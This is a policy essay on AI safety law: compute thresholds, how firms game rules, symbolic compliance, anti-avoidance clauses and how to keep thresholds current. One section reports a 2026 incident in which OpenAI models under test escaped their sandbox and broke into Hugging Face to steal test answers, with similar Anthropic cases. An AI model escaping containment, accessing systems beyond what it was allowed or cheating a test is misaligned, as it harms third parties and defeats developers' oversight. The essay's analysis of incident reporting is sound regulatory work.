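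An AI company competing to release its next model may be closer to the short-term case, so an open-ended duty might make it more cautious, but only if it expects someone to question its judgement. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which less precise norms produce more relevant information but are harder to enforce.

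### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares the official figures with emissions on the road. Real emissions were about 4% higher than the official ones in 2001 and about 37% higher by 2016. The EU began to phase in a more realistic test in 2017. The gap was 18–19% according to fuel meters in cars registered between 2021 and 2023, and 11–12% according to fuel logs kept by German drivers. These figures exclude plug-in hybrids.

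Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, interpret the growing gap under the old test as gaming. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, about 65% of the improvement in fuel economy measured in laboratories after the policy began was false. Some of the gap must have other causes, because it was already growing before the EU adopted its limits in 2009. But cars improved much more in the laboratory than on the road, as Goodhart's law predicts.

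In 2023, plug-in hybrids' real emissions were about five times the official figure, mainly because the test assumed that people would drive on battery power much more often than they did. Manufacturers could benefit from this imperfect proxy without manipulating anything, but it still weakened the policy. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their real emissions fell by only 1%.

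Reynaert and Sallee also found that gaming can leave buyers better off, because manufacturers save money and pass some of it on in lower prices. An AI company's customers might likewise get a cheaper model, but that would be little reassurance because a catastrophe could harm anyone.

Regulators discovered the size of the gap between laboratory and road emissions because they could measure emissions on the road. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the European Environment Agency says the European Commission must use the data to check whether laboratory results remain realistic. The Commission is also considering a mechanism that would tighten manufacturers' targets to offset growth in the gap. AI regulators have no similar way to measure danger, although they could compare compute totals with capability test results.

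### AI developers near a threshold

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took much less. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have a reason to use nearly all the compute below it, just as a firm avoiding rules that start at 50 employees might stop at 49. The disclosure therefore suggests efficient training more than avoidance, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose the size of any particular run.

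Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn gave no example of a developer limiting its training compute to stay under a threshold. Meta reported training compute well above the EU threshold for Llama 3.1 just before the AI Act came into force. Meta's disclosure is only weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the threshold, because the Act's duties for such models did not apply until later.

Public data could not show a spike like the French one even if it existed. The French researchers had records of about 200,000 manufacturers, while CSIS counted only about eighteen models above 10^25. Compute estimates are also much less accurate than company headcounts. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the spike was still visible with typical errors of about 12% in company size, but errors of about 65% would have almost hidden it. Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's models was off by more than that.

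A regulator could do better with private figures if it collects them from developers on both sides of the threshold. California requires no reports from developers that have stayed below 10^26 operations, so its officials could see unusually few models above the threshold but not unusually many below it.

How much a developer gains by staying under a threshold depends on the law. In California, a company already covered because of one large model gains little by keeping its next model small. The European duties are heavier and apply to each model separately, so a developer has a stronger reason to keep each new model under 10^25. The pressure is probably greatest on smaller companies, since leading developers would have to give up a lot of capability to stay below that figure.

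Some responses also do more harm than others. A developer that trains a smaller and weaker model has partly done what the legislature wanted, but one that interprets an unclear counting rule to get the lowest total has made the number less informative without changing the model. The French payroll evidence suggests that regulators should worry about this second response, and about plain misreporting, at least as much as the first. A training total, like the workforce size in French tax records, is usually reported by the company itself, and few outsiders can check it.

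### Safety on paper

A company under an open-ended duty can produce evidence of compliance without doing much to reduce the danger, even though it has no number to stay under. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *symbolic compliance*. In a 1992 study of 346 American organisations, Edelman examined how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but said little about what compliance involved. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which were visible signs of effort that an employer could adopt without changing whom it hired or promoted.

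Edelman's later work with colleagues found that when such cases reached court, judges increasingly treated an employer's policies and complaint procedures as evidence that it had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to define their own legal duty. Edelman did not think every such office was a sham, and some of the people who ran them did change their organisations.

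In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found the same weakness in other areas of American law, including environmental and securities law. Courts and regulators often reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance system. Krawiec argues there is little evidence that these systems reduce misconduct.

A British military accident shows how this can happen to a safety case. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and it should have identified the fire risk. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the work had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for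 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases, but recommended shorter ones that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. His review is a warning for anyone who wants AI developers to submit safety cases before release, because a developer that has already announced a release date has a strong reason to start from the conclusion that its model is safe.

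AI companies' published frameworks carry a similar risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept.

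These scores measure documents, so a company with a poor framework may still be careful in practice, and one with an excellent framework may ignore it. If regulators rewarded high scores, companies would have a reason to improve the text before their practices, and Goodhart's law would apply to the frameworks as well. ARI's complaint that leading developers have backed away from their commitments is more directly about conduct.

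AEI says one strength of the new state laws is that they hold developers to their safety commitments. That would prevent some of the backsliding ARI describes, but it would not improve a vague commitment.

There is more data on companies gaming rules than on companies gaming duties, but this doesn't show that they game rules more often. Researchers can plot company sizes around 50 employees or compare two measurements of a car's emissions, but they have no similar way to measure the gap between a company's actual care and reasonable care. Symbolic compliance with duties may be just as common, but it often comes to light only when an accident leads to an inquiry. If a law combines a compute threshold with an open-ended duty, developers can game the threshold to avoid the duty or satisfy the duty only on paper.

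### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities often respond to creative compliance with a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets them disregard an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. British courts developed a similar doctrine in the 1980s. In *Ramsay*, a taxpayer had created an artificial loss through a circle of loans and share deals that cancelled each other out and had no business purpose. The court considered the combined effect of the deals.

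British company law tried the same approach with orphan subsidiaries. From 1989 the test was whether one company had a stake in another and actually exercised control over it, and legislators deliberately chose not to define those terms further. Companies responded with joint ventures split exactly in half, so that each partner could say neither was in control. After *Ramsay*, tax advisers gave their schemes a business purpose and carefully recorded it in the minutes.

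Officials can also be reluctant to use such powers. British accounting regulators could require companies to depart from a detailed rule if following it would give a misleading picture, but McBarnet reported in 2001 that they had never used this power against creative compliance. Tax inspectors needed permission from head office before relying on *Ramsay*. The authorities feared that a judge might narrow the doctrine, and some officials thought the powers were too blunt. An unused power can still deter people who don't know how far it extends, but McBarnet warns that this effect soon wears off.

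These clauses make tax law less predictable because a taxpayer who has obeyed every specific rule may still owe the tax. Critics of the British doctrine said it was uncertain and retrospective and gave officials too much power. Authorities can respond with guidance and advance rulings, but advisers learn a little more from each ruling about where the limit is. Over time, the principle can turn back into a set of rules for people to work around.

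An AI law could contain a similar clause covering any model whose developer organised or reported the training mainly to keep total compute under the threshold. Purpose would be hard to prove. A tax scheme that loses money before tax is suspicious because nobody would want it without the tax benefit, but every AI developer has an ordinary commercial reason to use less compute. The regulator would need internal documents, and a well-advised company would make sure to record efficiency as its reason in them.

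The clause also raises a problem of principle, because it would treat equally dangerous models differently. Suppose two developers each train an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations. One stopped because its model had reached the performance it wanted, the other because its lawyers advised it to. The clause would bring only the second model under the law. Motive is a reasonable test in tax law, which is meant to collect money that people would have owed if they had not rearranged their affairs. But a safety law is meant to prevent harm, and the first model could cause as much harm as the second.

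The European Commission's power to designate models avoids this difficulty because it depends on a model's capabilities or impact, whatever its developer intended. But it creates uncertainty for every developer with a capable model below the threshold, whereas a purpose clause would mainly affect those that had planned to stay below it.

Narrower anti-avoidance rules create less uncertainty. California's revenue test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't escape it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, and officials don't have to decide why the subsidiary exists.

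## Can a number in a statute be kept up to date?

A compute threshold can go out of date even if no developer tries to avoid it, because training methods improve and chips get cheaper. Other precise tests in California's SB 53 can go out of date as well. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers, state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

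### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. The company had switched off some safety filters for the test and kept the models off the open internet. The models still got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for Californian legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

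KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. No injuries were reported. OpenAI published an account on 21 July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed incidents, and all three companies acted voluntarily.

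### Compute or the definition of an incident?

SB 53 requires a report only when the model is a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the event fits one of four definitions of a "critical safety incident". Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), does not show which threshold Snow meant.

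Some people have blamed the compute threshold, as McCandlish did when disclosing Anthropic's training figures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and Snow's answer seems to refer to that remark. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported a month after the law passed that outside analysts estimated a few models were above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. If those estimates are right, OpenAI was already a frontier developer. The incident definitions apply to frontier models, however, and it is still unclear whether they cover the two models in the test, because there seems to be no public compute total for either.

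Others have blamed the definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat both models as frontier models and still conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three of the four definitions require actual harm. If a model escapes its developer's control and spends four days breaking into other people's computers, its escape counts as a reportable loss of control only if it injures or kills somebody.

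The fourth definition covers deception, and Arnold and Llerena divide it into three parts:

- **The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring.** The agents did try to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available without hiding it.
- **This happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.** OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on a set task, not to see whether a model would attack a real company, so this part was arguably met. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly and says that it covers the kind of test OpenAI was running.
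- **The event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".** This is the hardest part to meet, since the attack did limited financial damage and was a long way from killing 50 people.

The definition probably kept the incident outside the law. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. That statement concerns the kind of incident, so it would apply regardless of the models' training compute. The compute threshold may also have excluded the incident, but a threshold of 10^25 would not by itself have required a report.

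Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 also used 10^26, so if Wiener is right, a lower compute threshold cannot be why it would have applied. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. Europe has both a lower compute threshold and different incident definitions, so comparing it with California doesn't show which matters more.

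Bodily injury is about as clear-cut a test as a law can have, and legislators chose it deliberately. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in September 2025 narrowed some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. Ten months later, that test excluded an event that legislators clearly wanted to know about.

Arnold and Llerena also object to the open-ended part of the definition. A company often can't tell whether a model practised deception until someone investigates, and an incident report is supposed to give officials the information to start an investigation. They would have companies report anything unexpected that shows a dangerous ability or a security failure, and would reserve the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

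### California's response

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on at least four changes to the law:

- placing independent evaluators inside the large developers' laboratories
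- having independent bodies verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control

In the order, the governor's office asks for a definition that covers "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The order doesn't mention the compute threshold, but "large frontier developer" is SB 53's term for a company above both the compute and revenue thresholds. The governor's office therefore seems to have assumed that the law already covered the companies and that the problem was the definition.

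The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes its recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development. The state would also gain the power to shut a model down in an emergency and to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

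None of the listed recommendations gives a compute figure. Under one, the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would require no compute threshold, but the state could hardly supervise the testing of every start-up's chatbot, so a legislature would still have to decide which companies have the heavier duties. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

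Two bills followed on 7 December, both co-sponsored by Attorney General Rob Bonta. He had sued OpenAI in November, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Both bills are early in the legislative process, so their terms may change.

AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced, would rewrite SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25. In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) says that AB 1 would also put evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

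SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would try to slow AI development directly. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, they could use only a set share of their computing power for frontier research and would have to wait for a set period after finishing a new model before using it to speed up that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

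Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they object mainly to its compute threshold. Both limits apply only to models above 10^25, so a company could avoid them by doing its research with smaller models. They think methods are improving so quickly that a new model below 10^25 could probably outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would leave available. The spending test has the same weakness, because it counts only research on models above 10^25. On this view, a threshold of 10^25, ten times lower than the present one, would already be out of date when it took effect. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

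### Should the number go up or down?

People who want to keep a compute threshold current can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, better training methods are a reason to lower it. If it is meant to pick out the few leading developers, larger training runs and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it.

The case for lowering the threshold can use the efficiency estimates behind the earlier projection. About 3.1 years passed between the executive order that introduced 10^26 and the bills of December 2026. At the slowest of the three rates in that projection, 2.83 times a year, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen over that period to

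10^26 ÷ 2.83^3.1 ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed to match what 10^26 operations achieved in 2023 would have fallen to about 4 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore not restore the coverage that 10^26 offered in 2023, even on the cautious estimate. Small developers may gain less from better methods than these averages suggest, so the figure of 4 × 10^23 is especially doubtful.

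The case for raising the threshold starts with the price of compute. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a run of 10^25 operations, about $10 million at Clark's 2024 prices, would cost $2.5 million in 2028 and about $600,000 in 2032. Many companies that are not at the frontier could then afford one.

A legislature can't both keep up with better training methods and spare small developers by moving one number. Lowering the threshold covers more of those developers, and raising it exempts more of the capable models. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements point towards a lower number. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which could be a reason either to cover the extra developers who can now afford them or to exempt those developers.

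### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has pressed for a federal AI safety law since June 2026. In an October post, former Trump adviser David Sacks attacked a draft bill circulating in Congress that would apply to models above a compute threshold of 10^25, and said Anthropic had written it. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

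Anthropic argues for a lower threshold because models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can already be dangerous. Its main evidence is McCandlish's disclosure about the company's own training runs. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, added at the August hearing that one of the models that had entered outside organisations' systems was not a frontier model. Guru asked whether legislators should lower the threshold now that less capable models were doing dangerous things. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has based the wider case for a federal law on the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control.

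That Anthropic model got in using very basic techniques, after a contractor mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The case shows that a weaker model can do unauthorised damage, but not that it could cause a catastrophe, which is what the compute threshold is meant to prevent.

Sacks objects partly to how far the threshold is below leading models. EconoTimes reports the argument that 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train those models, so the threshold would reach developers of much less capable systems. For Anthropic, at least, 100 times is far too high an estimate. If most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 was less than ten times below them.

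Sacks's argument about fixed costs is also harder to answer. If evaluators and audits cost every covered company $5 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up that had spent $10 million on its only large training run would have to raise another $5 million. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in the California bills apply only to the leading laboratories and would put those laboratories at a disadvantage.

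A financial test can protect start-ups whatever the compute threshold is. Under SB 27, a company that spends $50 million on research escapes both limits even if it trains a model with 10^26 operations. The compute test therefore does little to protect small companies and, as Lifland and colleagues point out, gives large ones a way to avoid the limits. A federal bill with a revenue or spending test could use a threshold of 10^25 or lower without covering most Silicon Valley companies.

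### Forecasts and actual counts

To test how quickly each threshold would cover more models, the table compares Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast with CSIS's May 2026 count and shows the growth needed to get from one to the other.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS count, May 2026 | about 18 | 3 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% range of the forecast | 103–306 | 45–148 |
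| Yearly growth needed to reach the median | about 2.4 times | about 3.6 times |

The forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 looks too high. If all developers' training runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler used for the largest models, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The number of models above 10^26 should then reach 81 about 20 months after the number above 10^25 does. The forecast would therefore require 81 models above 10^25 by spring 2027, more than four times as many as CSIS counted a year earlier.

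Secrecy about training compute makes this comparison rough. CSIS probably missed some models, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders have overestimated the compute used for others. More efficient training also lets developers use less compute, which forecasts based on compute growth would tend not to account for.

Even so, the forecast partly supports Sacks, since a threshold of 10^25 would cover perhaps nine times as many models by the end of 2028 as it did in 2026. But a law places duties on companies, and most developers release several models. If each developer had five models above the threshold, 165 models would mean 33 developers worldwide, many of them outside California. That would give a regulator much more work but fall far short of covering most of Silicon Valley. Sacks's "eventually" could still prove right in the 2030s if chips keep getting cheaper and nobody changes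 the threshold.

The forecast also weakens Sacks's implied alternative of keeping the threshold at 10^26. That threshold would cover a fast-growing number of models too, so it only postpones the problem. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 10^26 threshold would reach any given number of models about 20 months after a 10^25 threshold does.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That number hardly changes, so a regulator could plan its staff around it. Start-ups would also stay exempt as chips got cheaper.

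A relative threshold is also less burdensome for developers than it first appears. The record for the largest run can only rise, and the threshold rises with it, so a developer whose model is below the threshold today knows the model will still be below it in five years.

To apply a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, a developer has to know the size of that run, which a competitor may keep secret. Ord's account of Grok 4 implies a total of about 2 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at 2 × 10^25. Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models would put it at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered under the first estimate and exempt under the second. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures privately and publishing the threshold once a year.

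The more serious problem is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If the record really is 10^27 operations, a relative threshold would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. One company could also change which models the law covers by training an enormous but inefficient model. A run of 10^28 operations would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt every model trained with less than that, however capable.

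A relative threshold therefore works much better for dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else, such as finding software flaws, than for fixed dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. A law could set a relative threshold for general models and a lower, fixed threshold, like the one in the revoked executive order, for biological models.

### Who changes the number, and how fast?

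California has relied on new legislation to update its threshold. The number 10^26 dates from October 2023, legislators put it into SB 53 in September 2025, and it was still there in December 2026. The law is very predictable between amendments, but nobody can predict when the next one will come or how far it will go. An embarrassing hack led to two bills in five months, and one of them would impose its first limits less than four months after its introduction. A developer that planned a year of research in December could have to change its plans in April.

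Legislators foresaw that SB 53 would need updating and, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, directed state agencies to keep its requirements current. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law applied to them, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Heim and Koessler claim these same advantages for compute.

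The annual review barely reduces predictability, because the department can only recommend changes. Developers get a public warning, and the number stays the same until the legislature votes to change it. But that vote is the slowest step, and the review doesn't speed it up. Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but officials can't update the law themselves, and AB 1 came before the first review was due.

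Earlier Californian proposals would have let officials update thresholds or definitions. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the compute threshold by regulation, with the statutory definition as a fallback if the agency had not acted by January 2027, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but legislators removed this power before the bill passed, according to analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use 10^26 or an adjusted threshold set by a new commission.

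Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have a narrow rulemaking power, mainly to refine which incidents and which unreleased models companies must report on. The narrow scope limits the uncertainty, since companies know which parts of the law can change. Such a power would probably have been enough to fix the definition that left out the Hugging Face incident.

The EU has gone furthest in making its threshold easy to update. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure through a *delegated act*, a measure that amends part of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Developers therefore get some notice, and the Act lists the kinds of change that can justify a new number. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 consolidated text. The Commission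 has less need to change it than California does, because it can designate a dangerous model below the threshold without changing the law for everyone else.

A legislature could also write the changes into the statute in advance. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, and a law could similarly halve its compute threshold every January. Developers could then plan years ahead. But the legislature would have to guess the right rate, and estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely.

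| Method | Who decides | Can it follow better training methods? | What a developer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Legislature | Yes, but slowly and irregularly | The current number, but not when it will change |
| Annual review (SB 53) | Legislature, on an agency's advice | Only if the legislature acts | As above, with a yearly warning |
| Agency regulation (SB 1047) | State agency | Yes | Which parts can change, but not how far |
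| Delegated act (EU) | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Yes | The grounds for a change, with at least a few months' notice |
| Relative threshold | Whoever trains the largest model | No, it moves the other way | That the number won't fall |
| Fixed schedule | Legislature, once | Only if it guessed the rate correctly | Every future number |

Lowering a threshold, unlike raising it, can bring in models that already exist. SB 53 covers any company that has ever trained a model above the threshold. If AB 1 keeps that wording, a developer that finished a model of 3 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would become a frontier developer without training anything new. A legislature can give older models more time to comply, as the EU did when it gave models already on the market until August 2027. The delay adds little risk if those models have proved harmless in use, but the law would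 need to exclude from it any models that developers keep improving.

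## Can an open-ended duty be applied predictably?

Developers above any compute threshold still have to work out what a duty such as "mitigate systemic risks" requires. Supporters of determinate rules assume that officials apply such duties erratically and that companies respond by giving up useful work. Raban, in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, rejects the first assumption and argues that bright-line rules are no more certain or predictable than vague norms. Some evidence bears on both assumptions, but most of it comes from outside AI.

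### Too much care or too little

A company under a vague duty can't be sure how much care a court will demand. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) found that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much care or too little. Their earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics.

Uncertainty about what a court will require can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, because a careless company may escape liability and so can expect to pay for only part of the harm it causes. But it also gives the company a reason to take extra precautions, since each one lowers the chance that a court will find it liable at all.

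To see which effect is stronger, start from a company that already takes the right amount of care. At that point, one small further precaution costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents. Let q be the chance that a court holds the company liable, and H the expected harm that remains. The precaution lowers H by ΔH and q by Δq. The company will take too much care if

Δq × H > (1 − q) × ΔH

and too little if the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side is what the company gains from looking more careful in court. The right-hand side is the part of the prevented harm that it would probably not have paid for anyway.

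In the invented example below, a company chooses among three safety programmes and pays for all the harm if a court finds it liable. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Price | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost if liability falls sharply | Company's cost if liability falls slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 60 | 70 | 64 (90% chance of liability) | **28** (30%) |
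| Middle | 20 | 40 | **60** | 40 (50%) | 30 (25%) |
| Extensive | 35 | 30 | 65 | **38** (10%) | 41 (20%) |

The middle programme is best for society. If the law clearly required it, the company would buy it for $20 million and owe no damages.

If the chance of liability falls sharply, the company buys the extensive programme instead. Moving up from the middle programme costs $15 million and prevents only $10 million of harm, but it cuts the company's expected damages from $20 million to $3 million. Critics of vague duties fear this chilling effect. If the chance falls slowly, the company buys the basic programme. Moving up to the middle programme would cost $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm, but it would cut the company's expected damages by only $8 million.

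Calfee and Craswell show that a company may take too much or too little care even if courts are unbiased, meaning they are equally likely to ask for slightly too much or slightly too little. The company is more likely to take too much care when a lot of expected harm remains even at the best level of care, because it then has more to lose from an adverse judgment. It is more likely to take too little when the best level of care removes nearly all the risk. Companies that dislike risk tend to take too much care.

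The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a careless company had to pay only for the harm it caused beyond what a careful company would have caused, it would owe almost nothing for falling slightly short of the standard of care. It would then have no reason to take extra care as a safety margin, and uncertainty about the standard could only make it too careless.

For AI catastrophes, uncertainty probably leads to too little care, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. If Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer still has a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, its expected loss is only $5 million, so it gains little from looking more careful in court. The chilling effect seems more plausible for harms a developer could pay for in full, such as losses from a chatbot's bad financial advice.

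Reducing this uncertainty may help both regulators and companies. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law-review article, concludes that companies tend to take more compliant positions and end up better off when uncertainty is lower. A 2017 paper, summarised that year in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, found that legal uncertainty harms companies when officials are more likely to act against larger departures from the law. A regulator with few staff would probably focus on the worst cases in this way, so AI companies have their own reasons to want guidance.

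### Thirty-one norms against five hundred rules

A vague duty creates more uncertainty when officials read it differently. Few people have measured how consistently inspectors in any industry interpret such duties, and the best evidence comes from nursing homes.

Australia introduced 31 broad norms for nursing homes in 1987, after a series of scandals. Governments, owners, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them together. Under one norm, staff should respect residents' dignity, and under another, homes should provide a "homelike environment". By contrast, the United States had more than 500 federal rules for nursing homes by 1986, and with state rules added, most inspectors were supposed to check over a thousand.

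John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite began the research reported in *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) convinced that nobody could apply the Australian norms consistently. To test this, they and their colleagues sent an independent rater, an experienced nurse, into a sample of 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The rater and the team could not discuss the norms during the visit, and each rated the home on every norm as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before seeing the other's ratings.

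The two sides gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes. For the homes' total scores, the sum of all 31 ratings, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. American studies had found much less agreement.

| Where | Homes | Time between visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | None | 0.93 on the total score |
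| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 faults |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the Australian study counted agreement on every rating and the American ones counted only faults. Suppose two teams check the same 500 rules and each cites 20 faults, five of which both teams cite. They agree on five of the 35 different faults cited, or 14%. The Australian method would also count the 465 rules that neither team faulted, so they would agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%.

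Braithwaite and Braithwaite show that easy agreement on "met" ratings can't explain the Australian result. For 12 of the 31 norms, fewer than half the homes complied, and the two sides agreed about failures as often as about successes. So the Australian inspectors were consistent, but nobody knows how far the Americans fell short of them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their conclusion about the two countries "may simply not be true".

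A Wisconsin research project allows a comparison within one country. Pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on only 11 quality-of-care criteria and reached an average reliability of 0.78, so American raters could agree fairly well when they had a short list. Their ratings were almost unrelated to the number of faults that government inspectors cited under the full set of rules.

### Why more rules gave less consistency

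Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries. Their explanation begins with the fact that no inspector can keep a thousand rules in mind. One American said that inspectors used about a tenth of them repeatedly and never used most of the rest. A team with a pharmacist found pharmacy faults, and a team with a lawyer found violations of patients' rights. One team found food problems too serious to investigate before its deadline, so it marked every dietary rule as "met" and left the problems to a dietician who came two weeks later.

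American inspectors mostly decided first that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. They could cite the same problem under a rule that made it a repeat violation or under one that carried no real consequences, so the long list of rules gave them more discretion. Australian teams had only 31 norms, so they could discuss each one, and they had to give the home's managers reasons for each rating.

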